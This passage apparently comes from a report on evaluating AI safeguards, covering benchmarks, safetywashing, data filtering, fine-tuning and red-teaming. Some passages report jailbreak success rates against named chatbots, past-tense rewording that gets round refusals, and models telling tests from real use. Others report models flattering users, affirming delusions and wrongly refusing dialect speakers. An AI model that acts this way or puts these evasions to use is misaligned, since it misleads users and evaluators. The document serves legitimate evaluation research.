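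In the benchmark study, Khan and Hadfield-Menell replaced school subjects with types of harm, and exams and interviews with benchmarks. For each type of harm, they calculated how closely different benchmarks' rankings of the 13 models matched, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They compared this with how closely the rankings for different types of harm matched within one benchmark. A type of harm passed if the match between benchmarks was closer than the match between types of harm.

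Four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly. Fraud passed by the widest margin, at 0.84 against 0.81. Adult content passed with both figures at about 0.85, and physical harm and economic harm each passed by less than 0.01. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly failed. The other three categories failed badly: hate, harassment and violence (0.39 against 0.72), political campaigning (0.37 against 0.76) and privacy (0.29 against 0.69).

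The benchmarks' lack of agreement on privacy and hate is easier to interpret than their agreement on fraud. Within each benchmark, a model that did well on one type of harm usually did well on the others, as would happen if the benchmarks mainly measured a general readiness to refuse. Including models stripped of their refusals probably strengthened this pattern, because those models comply with almost anything. The agreement on fraud may therefore partly reflect which models refuse most. On privacy and hate, the benchmarks did not agree even with this common tendency.

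The disputed answers suggest that scorers disagreed because they defined an unsafe answer differently. When prompts asked how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information, some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions. Other prompts touched on race or politics, and models often refused but explained the subject anyway. A scorer looking for ethical concerns might mark such an answer as unsafe, while another might count it as a refusal. A better AI judge would not settle these disagreements about definitions. A developer who reports that a safeguard reduced "hate" by half therefore has to say whose definition of hate the test used.

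The study has limits. Its four standard chat models are small, with seven to nine billion weights each. The scorers differ in so many ways that the results can't separate the effect of the judge from that of its instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched categories by name, so two benchmarks' "privacy" prompts may cover different things. They call this part of the work exploratory.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Model rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly, so a good result on one cannot substitute for a result on another. The benchmarks may still be sound, since two tests can define bias differently and both be sensible.

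### Safetywashing

A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to any safeguard. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score, the weighted combination of its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability score.

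Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

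Most of the bias tests in the study, and all of the tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), had weak or moderately negative correlations with model ability. On two kinds of test, more capable models clearly did worse. They flattered users' opinions more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A low correlation with ability does not prove that a test is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

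Desai and colleagues found that one version of BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already warned that when a BBQ question supplies enough information to work out the answer, a model can get it right through good reading comprehension. Yet Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on these questions is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Buyers may therefore mistake a measure of reasoning for evidence of fair treatment.

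Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that the correlation between safety scores and general ability can depend on how the safety scores are calculated. They examined tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when the researchers gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones.

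R-Judge's official score has a stranger flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, which gives it a score of

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

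That beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. A safeguard could raise a model's score on this benchmark by making it far too cautious.

Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from small samples can mislead. Across seven models, two safety tests appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's correlations come from only 13 models, so they warrant similar caution, especially where the margins are small.

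To avoid safetywashing, testers can compare the same model with and without the safeguard. Both versions have nearly the same general ability, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. Comparing this year's model with last year's doesn't control for general ability.

### The evaluation gap

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68 per cent relied on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Such tests cannot detect a safeguard that weakens over a long conversation, as OpenAI has said its own can, or a user's dependence on the model that builds up over months. The review also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks covered only risks their designers had defined in advance.

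Most benchmarks also did not measure how severe a failure was. Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent reduced safety mainly or entirely to a pass or a fail. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels. Even with a graded scale, Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how much harm each point represents.

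The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It cites a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic had benchmark scores similar to those of their counterparts, but made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. In another study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

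Bengio and colleagues give other reasons for the gap. Models can find the right answers to multiple-choice tests through shortcuts, and no set of prompts can cover every way of asking. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some models' training. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

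People who build benchmarks share some of these doubts. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who hoped that their benchmarks would guide progress, allow comparisons and hold companies to account. Some didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those working in industry said that their companies relied instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Five interviews can't establish what the whole industry does, but they suggest that outsiders may rarely see the evidence closest to ordinary use.

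### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap to run. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for many more studies with people, also describes them as fast, reproducible and increasingly standardised. If an update accidentally makes a model more willing to explain how to hide an eating disorder, a benchmark containing such requests can reveal the regression before release, whereas a trial with patients might take a year to find it.

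Wallach and colleagues report hearing the objection that current evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them". They reply that this is not good enough now that people use these systems in so many settings. Both are partly right, because the standard of evidence should depend on the decision. To check whether an update made a model's behaviour worse, a developer needs only a benchmark that covers that behaviour and uses the same prompts, judge and threshold before and after the update. A claim that the update made teenagers safer needs evidence linking the score to what happens to teenagers.

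To show that a safety benchmark measures harm, researchers would have to calibrate its scores against harm that occurs in practice. The easier part is accounting for exposure. Yu and colleagues estimate it by multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common that request is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was a little over twice as high for hate. Hateful requests were also almost three times as common in a collection of real chats, which made the estimated exposure about six times as high.

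The number of users matters just as much. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, a GPT model and a Claude model both gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. Because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the GPT model. They stress that this estimate is an illustration based on assumptions about use and severity, not a count of people harmed. In the earlier formula, this approach improves the estimates of N, e and r but leaves h unknown.

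To estimate h, researchers would need to measure outcomes for people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to estimate something different, how much AI increases a malicious person's ability to cause harm. Researchers would run experiments in which people use several models, use regression to find how the results vary with the models' benchmark scores, and predict the result for a new model from its scores alone. They would repeat the human experiments as spot checks and whenever the predicted danger crossed a threshold.

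The same approach could test benchmarks of crisis support. A provider with 20 versions of a chatbot that have different failure rates on a benchmark could survey each version's users about whether they sought help. If users of the versions with lower failure rates sought help more often, the benchmark would have some predictive validity for help-seeking. A better score would be no evidence that more people were getting help if help-seeking were the same across versions.

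Newer versions might attract different users, which could spoil the comparison, so the provider would have to assign versions at random or adjust carefully for who used them. Twenty versions is also a small sample, as Wang and colleagues' vanishing trade-off shows, so the investigators would need to check the prediction on versions they had not used to make it. Once a benchmark is known to predict an outcome, developers have a reason to train models to do well on it, and a model can learn to give answers that score well without helping anyone more. The old calibration would then be misleading, and investigators would have to collect new outcomes from people who used the new model.

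## How data filtering and fine-tuning are tested, and whom they can hurt

In the standard test of data filtering or fine-tuning, researchers train or tune two versions of a model that differ only in the safeguard, give both the same prompts and compare the answers. This lets them observe how the model would have answered without the safeguard, a kind of counterfactual that nobody can observe for a person.

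### Two versions of one model

To test a filter, researchers train one model on all the collected text and another on only the text the filter keeps, with the same design and amount of training. To test fine-tuning, they copy a finished model and tune only one copy. They then count harmful outputs from each version and check its general ability, since a safeguard can also make a model much less useful. A thorough test also reports both results separately for different groups of users.

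This comparison estimates the safeguard's effect on r, the rate of bad responses in the earlier formula, for the prompts in the test. It also guards against safetywashing, but it doesn't measure how many people are at risk or how a bad answer affects them.

It is hard to make two versions of a model differ in only one respect. A filter shrinks the collection, so the filtered model must either train on less text or repeat some of it. Two training runs on identical data can also produce slightly different models by chance. Repeating each run would show how large those differences are, but pretraining costs so much that researchers often train only one model of each kind.

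Fine-tuning is also hard to test because extra training of any sort can change a model's behaviour. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a control for this in a test of training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The researchers turned each trivia question into two prompts, one from a user who believes a wrong answer and one from a user who believes the right one. One copy of the model learned to correct the first user and agree with the second. A "sham" copy trained on the same prompts and the same pool of replies, but with the labels "preferred" and "rejected" shuffled at random. A third copy got no extra training. If the sham copy also became less sycophantic than the untrained one, the content of the training could not explain all of the first copy's improvement.

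The prompts from users who are right keep the model from learning to disagree with everyone. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model against sycophancy can also make it worse at revising its answers when it should.

### How a filter chooses what to remove

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words. A program deletes every document that contains one of them. Google researchers used this method to make C4, a collection of English web pages that they and others used to train language models. They took their list from a project meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

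Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist to see what the list had removed. It had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8 per cent) but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 per cent were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

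Dodge and colleagues then used a statistical model, trained on tweets and census data, to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07 per cent of C4. These figures imply that its share would have been only about 0.11 per cent without the blocklist, so a model would still have had little of the dialect to learn from. Most of the scarcity arose earlier, from what the web contains, what the crawler collected and what other filters removed. The estimates are rough, because a model trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of a web page. Dodge and colleagues examined only the data, so they did not measure how much worse a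 model becomes without the deleted pages.

A toxicity classifier scores whole passages instead of single words. People label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and a program is trained to predict their labels. The developer then runs the program over the collection and deletes every document that scores above a threshold. The best-known classifier in this research is Perspective, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw. It is designed to detect rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the text is, so a text that scores 0.7 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but is not necessarily more abusive.

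A filter's threshold determines how much harmless text it removes along with the abuse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) applied Perspective to C4 and found that a threshold of 0.2 kept 85 per cent of the documents, 0.1 kept 57 per cent and 0.05 kept 22 per cent. Only about 0.6 per cent of C4 scored 0.5 or more, meaning a document was at least as likely to be toxic as not. The strictest filter therefore removed roughly 130 documents for each one that scored that high.

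Likelihood-based filtering uses a language model to find documents that share a point of view. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, first trained a model on unfiltered text. They then wrote "trigger phrases", short sentences typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as white supremacism. For each document d and trigger phrase t, they attached the phrase to the opening of the document and had the model calculate

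log p(t | d),

the logarithm of the probability that the phrase would come next. The score is high when the phrase fits what precedes it, as a racist slogan would fit a racist pamphlet but not a recipe. They deleted documents whose highest score across all the phrases passed a threshold.

This method can catch a hateful page that contains no forbidden word, but it also catches pages that discuss hatred or argue against it. Eleven staff at Cohere, the company where Ngo and colleagues worked, read a sample of documents. Of those the method proposed to remove, 83 per cent were harmless, 9.4 per cent were harmful, and 5.9 per cent explained or opposed harmful views. Harmful documents were far less common among those it proposed to keep, at 0.7 per cent. Ngo and colleagues eventually chose a threshold that deleted 3.7 per cent of the collection.

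Ngo and colleagues also trained small models on the different versions of the data. The model trained on likelihood-filtered text produced less toxic output, as scored by Perspective, than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with a blocklist. On two standard language tests, it did better than the blocklist model but worse than the unfiltered one. They did not report results by dialect or social group.

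### The detoxification studies of 2021

Two studies in 2021 did look at groups. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on C4 and models of the same design on the three filtered versions. They gave each model the openings of web texts and sampled 25 continuations per opening. With toxic openings, the chance that Perspective would rate at least one of the 25 as toxic fell from 87 per cent for the standard model to 41 per cent for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. With harmless openings, it fell from 44 to 17 per cent.

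Human raters agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that the Perspective classifier rated as very likely toxic were acceptable to them. About 30 per cent of the strictly filtered model's flagged continuations contained the word "gay". The training filter and the automatic test both relied on Perspective, so the test lacked construct validity and could not detect the classifier's own mistakes.

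The strictest filter also made the model much less capable. It predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on a reading test fell from 50 to 35 per cent. But this model had learned from only 22 per cent of the documents. Training another model on a random 22 per cent would have shown how much of the damage came from losing variety and how much from losing the particular texts removed for their Perspective scores.

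To compare groups, Welbl and colleagues measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The standard model's loss was almost the same on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised both losses, but more for female actors. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest for the standard model to predict, but its loss increased the most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the standard model already predicted much better.

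Filtering also reduced toxic output for the people who lost coverage. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, the strictest filter lowered human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations from 0.11 to 0.02, compared with a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned tweets. Perspective's scores still showed a gap between the dialects after filtering, but the human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each combination, found no clear difference. Speakers of African American English might therefore have met less abuse from a model that was worse at following what they wrote.

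Small differences in loss do not prove that a filter is fair. Welbl and colleagues showed this for filters that block a finished model's output. If such a filter always lets through at least a share ε of the model's texts, it cannot raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by more than

−ln(ε) ÷ n,

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose that a badly biased filter blocks nine out of ten texts about women. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss could rise by at most ln(10) ÷ 100, or about 0.02, which looks negligible beside a typical loss of 3.4. A tester who looked only at loss would miss that the product had almost stopped writing about women.

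*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One fine-tuned the model on inoffensive comments, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. To compare dialects, the study used tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so differences in subject matter could not explain the results.

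Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, a form of loss that can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They tested the other steering method at different strengths. Without it, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, and at the greatest strength it was almost 400 times as high.

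Crowdworkers then compared the treated models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2 for 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of prompts in African American English strayed from the subject more often and were less fluent. The sample was small, and some of the decline in quality was probably because the methods were trained on news-site comments, not tweets. That mismatch alone would not explain why quality fell more for one dialect.

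Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities because minorities are their targets. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity, and every safeguard built on it repeats the error. Welbl and colleagues therefore saw the trade-off as a flaw in current methods that less biased classifiers might fix.

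The models in these experiments were tiny by today's standards and only continued a text, whereas a modern chatbot follows instructions and has gone through several rounds of fine-tuning. The size of the losses therefore can't be carried over to current products, but the same mechanism could still operate wherever a developer filters with a classifier that mistakes a dialect for abuse. Neither team studied users. Xu and colleagues argued that speakers might have to switch to White-aligned English to get good service, or give up on the product. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a study of people.

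### An average gain and a minority's loss

An invented example shows what breaking results down by group can add. A chatbot receives only harmless requests, 10 per cent of them from speakers of a minority dialect. Before the developer adds a filter, 2 per cent of answers are toxic and the chatbot wrongly refuses 3 per cent of requests, both for dialect speakers and for everyone else. The filter halves toxic answers for both groups, but it misclassifies some requests in the dialect, which doubles wrongful refusals for its speakers.

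| | Other users (900,000 requests) | Dialect speakers (100,000 requests) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers before | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Toxic answers after | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful refusals before | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrongful refusals after | 27,000 | 6,000 | 33,000 |

The developer could truthfully report that toxic answers had halved while wrongful refusals had risen from 3.0 to 3.3 per cent. The majority benefit from the filter and lose nothing. Speakers of the dialect get 1,000 fewer toxic answers but 3,000 more refusals, so they are better off only if a toxic answer is more than three times as bad as a refusal. The counts alone can't show whether it is, because refusing to help with a benefits claim may do more harm than refusing to tell a joke.

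A typical test would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about 100 in the dialect, and the expected number of refusals among them would rise from three to six, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 requests in the dialect, the expected number would rise from 60 to 120, which chance would hardly ever produce. Testers therefore have to collect far more prompts from small groups than a random sample would contain. They can also write each request in both dialects, as in Xu and colleagues' matched tweets, so that differences in what people ask for can't explain a difference in refusals.

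### Filtering out knowledge

Recent filtering experiments have concentrated on dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Their fullest filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms drawn from some 24,000 biology papers and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of the collection. A classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to delete. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

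For one of the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues used a cruder filter that deleted every document the word list caught, about 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. To keep the comparison fair, they repeated a little text in the filtered models' training data so that all the models trained on the same total amount.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of non-hazardous facts related to biological weapons. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, which could have distorted the comparison. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge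 outside biology.

The effects of filtering also lasted. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models still resisted better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. Further training even on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

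But a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied passages together. How much the filter reduces harm therefore depends on what attackers can find elsewhere and how much effort they will make, which a model's test score doesn't measure.

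Filtering has been less successful against toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other experiments in which models were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, then tuned for safety. These models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can keep a model from learning a precise fact about a virus because few documents contain it. They suggest that a model needs no rare facts to be rude, and that it may be worse at recognising abuse if it has never seen any. Welbl and colleagues found weak evidence of this in 2021, when a toxicity detector built on their strictly filtered model was slightly less accurate than one built on the standard model.

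*Deep Ignorance* does not show whom the filter might hurt. The researchers tested ordinary school and college biology separately from other subjects, a sensible check on side effects, but did not compare results across dialects or groups of users. They acknowledge that deleting so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. A nursing student or a farmer with sick animals might notice such a change first, since their questions use many of the same words as the deleted documents.

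### Whether fine-tuning carries over

Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers to the kind of question used in a test without changing related behaviour. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them, or sentence them to death, in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had made models describe Black people more favourably when asked about them explicitly, but it had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

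That training would have appeared successful on a bias test that names racial groups. People whom a model judged by their writing, such as job applicants, would be exposed to the remaining prejudice and might never learn why they were rejected. Hofmann and colleagues used hypothetical decisions, so their results do not show how many real applicants such a model has harmed.

Testers can check whether the gains from fine-tuning extend beyond cases like the training examples by holding back some tests that resemble neither those examples nor the main benchmark. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reported that training Anthropic's models on cases like those in a test raised their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A developer who had run only the first test would have overestimated the benefit.

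Fine-tuning can also improve one kind of safety while worsening another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three OpenAI models after users protested that the company's newer models had lost the warmth of GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as panic attacks, self-harm and loneliness. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies.

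| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newest model was better at noticing danger but more inclined to give advice that should come from a professional. This change was not visible in the combined score, which did not differ significantly between the three models. The differences were much larger within some conversations. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. A teenager in danger and an adult seeking help with panic might therefore be better served by different models.

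The three models differ in size, design and training data as well as fine-tuning, so this was not a paired comparison, and the results can't show that any one safeguard caused either change. Keeman and Keeman had no human experts check the scores, and the first author's company owns the scoring software. The scripted users also carried on the same way whatever the model replied, unlike real people. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more and were occasionally outstanding, but they did not study users. OpenAI could test the trade-off more directly by running the same conversations on copies of one model saved before and after a round of safety training.

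Such a test would need to include long conversations. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small experiment with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Models criticised the beliefs correctly when they saw them in isolation, but affirmed them in conversation. An instruction on the fourth turn to be honest produced some disagreement, but this faded within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject. Luthra changed the instructions rather than the training, and ran most of the tests on one model. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that trained behaviour can also weaken in long conversations.

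## What red-teaming can and cannot show

A paired test of a safeguard usually uses prompts written in advance, so it can miss failures its designers did not imagine. Red-teamers search for these failures by posing as adversaries who want a forbidden answer or as ordinary users who might get a dangerous one by accident, and they adjust their approach based on what they find. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" thought like the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and computer security specialists later adopted the term for simulated break-ins.

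In an audit on a fixed sample, by contrast, testers give every system the same set of conversations and compare failure rates. In monitoring, a company examines what its real users ask and receive. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about one particular medicine. A red team might find the fault in an afternoon by following hunches. Auditors would find it only if their sample included the medicine, but they could then say which of ten chatbots handled it worst. Monitoring would let the company count how many users had asked about it that month. Published tests often mix these methods, so readers have to work out which one produced a percentage to know what it means.

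### From scope to retest

A red team first decides which product, harms and users it will consider. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the institute's questions before it had finished testing. One was how easily a student could get round a reminder meant to discourage homework shortcuts. Publishing questions early makes it harder for testers to report only the findings that suit them.

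The organisers then recruit testers, who may be specialists, members of the public or AI models that role-play. The testers record every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones. Other people or an AI judge label the answers, and the disagreements over definitions that affect benchmarks arise here too. The developer changes the model or the product in response, and the team tests it again.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. 324 American crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful in 38,961 conversations, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned them to four kinds of model without telling them which one they were using. The first had no safeguard. The second was prompted with examples of good behaviour. The third wrote 16 answers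 and offered only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The model that selected its answers was the hardest to attack at every size, although it tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The examples of good behaviour made no significant difference, although they had been effective in the same company's earlier tests with fixed prompts. Testers who could change their approach exposed a weakness that the fixed prompts missed.

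Random assignment makes this better evidence about safeguards than most red-teaming, because the most skilled testers could not all choose the same model. The experiment is still imperfect because testers may have improved with practice, and the models were not all tested over the same period. The researchers built two of the safeguards from attacks on the model with the examples, so some of those attacks must have come before any tests of those two safeguards.

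### Why a count of failures is not a rate of harm

Red-teamers try the requests they expect to cause failures, so their attempts are not a representative sample of what people ask. The number of failures they find also depends on how hard they look. In the Anthropic exercise, testers made 17,739 of the attempts on a single model because the researchers wanted training data from it. At each turn the testers saw two answers and picked the worse one, which gave them twice as many chances to find a failure as a user would have had.

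What red-teaming finds also depends on who does it. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts. Of the 115 participants who completed a demographic survey, one identified as Hispanic and none reported being under 25. The data probably don't include failures that only a teenager would have thought to provoke.

A red team's success rate can mislead, as an invented example shows. A red team makes 1,000 requests for help with a rare crime and gets 300 bad answers. It also asks a common question about painkillers 1,000 times and gets 2 bad answers. One user in ten million asks about the crime, and one in a hundred asks about painkillers. If a service with a billion users gives bad answers at the same rates, it gives 30 about the crime and 20,000 about painkillers. Fixing the crime answers first would be right only if each bad one did several hundred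 times as much damage as each bad answer about painkillers.

People who build red-teaming datasets tend to concentrate on searching for successful attacks. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 of them in eight countries. Twenty described red-teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts, and judged their work by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen of the 22 studied only exchanges of one prompt and one answer, as most safety benchmarks do.

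All 22 people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Ten reused other people's datasets, and so adopted those people's decisions about what counts as harm. The researchers conclude that practitioners overlook the setting in which people use a model and the differences between users. Only three interviewees worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about public datasets than about the private exercises companies run before a launch.

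An earlier paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), criticized how companies and governments use the term "red-teaming". It surveyed research and known industry cases and found that exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, who took part and what happened afterwards. The paper accepted that red-teaming could help companies make their systems safer, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. If a company announces only that it has "red-teamed" a model, the public cannot tell from this what the testers looked for or whether the problems they found were fixed.

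### The rule of three

Even a perfect result leaves room for many failures. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that testers see no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If none of n independent attempts gets past a safeguard, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any success rate p that would make that result less than 5 per cent likely. The probability of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

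After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. If a billion ChatGPT users each made one request of the tested kind every week, there could be up to 300,000 bad answers a week. If only the 0.15 per cent who show signs of suicidal planning, or 1.5 million people, made such a request, there could be up to 450. Testers would need about 4.5 million trials without a failure to lower that limit to one.

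These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. A team that runs 100 prompts 100 times each has made 10,000 trials, but if failures depend mainly on how a request is worded, these provide little more information than 100 trials would, and the limit is closer to 3 per cent. Adversarial trials may be harder than ordinary requests, which would make the limit too pessimistic for most users. They may also leave out whole kinds of request, and finding no failures provides no evidence about those.

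### Four chatbots against a determined user

In June 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman of McGill University published *Online Harms AI Audit*, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. They chose ten harmful goals from six categories in a Canadian online safety bill, including child self-harm and incitement to violence. An AI model played a user who pursued one of these goals over several turns, in English or French. A second AI model scored the answers, and an attempt counted as successful if the chatbot fully complied at any point.

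Of 420 attempts, 145 (35 per cent) succeeded, but the rate varied widely. Where possible, the team tested each company's model both in the public app or website and through the developer interface, which other firms use to build their own products. Through the developer interface, 62 per cent of attempts against Gemini and ChatGPT succeeded, compared with only 2 per cent of 60 attempts against a Claude model. On the public versions, the rate was 67 per cent for Gemini, 38 per cent for ChatGPT and 5 per cent for Meta AI, where a classifier blocked most requests before the model could answer.

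The public version of ChatGPT looks much safer than the developer version, but Steel and colleagues warn that this may not be due to the filters OpenAI adds. The public version was mostly running a different, smaller model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the filters from that of the model. For Gemini, the public version was no safer than the developer version.

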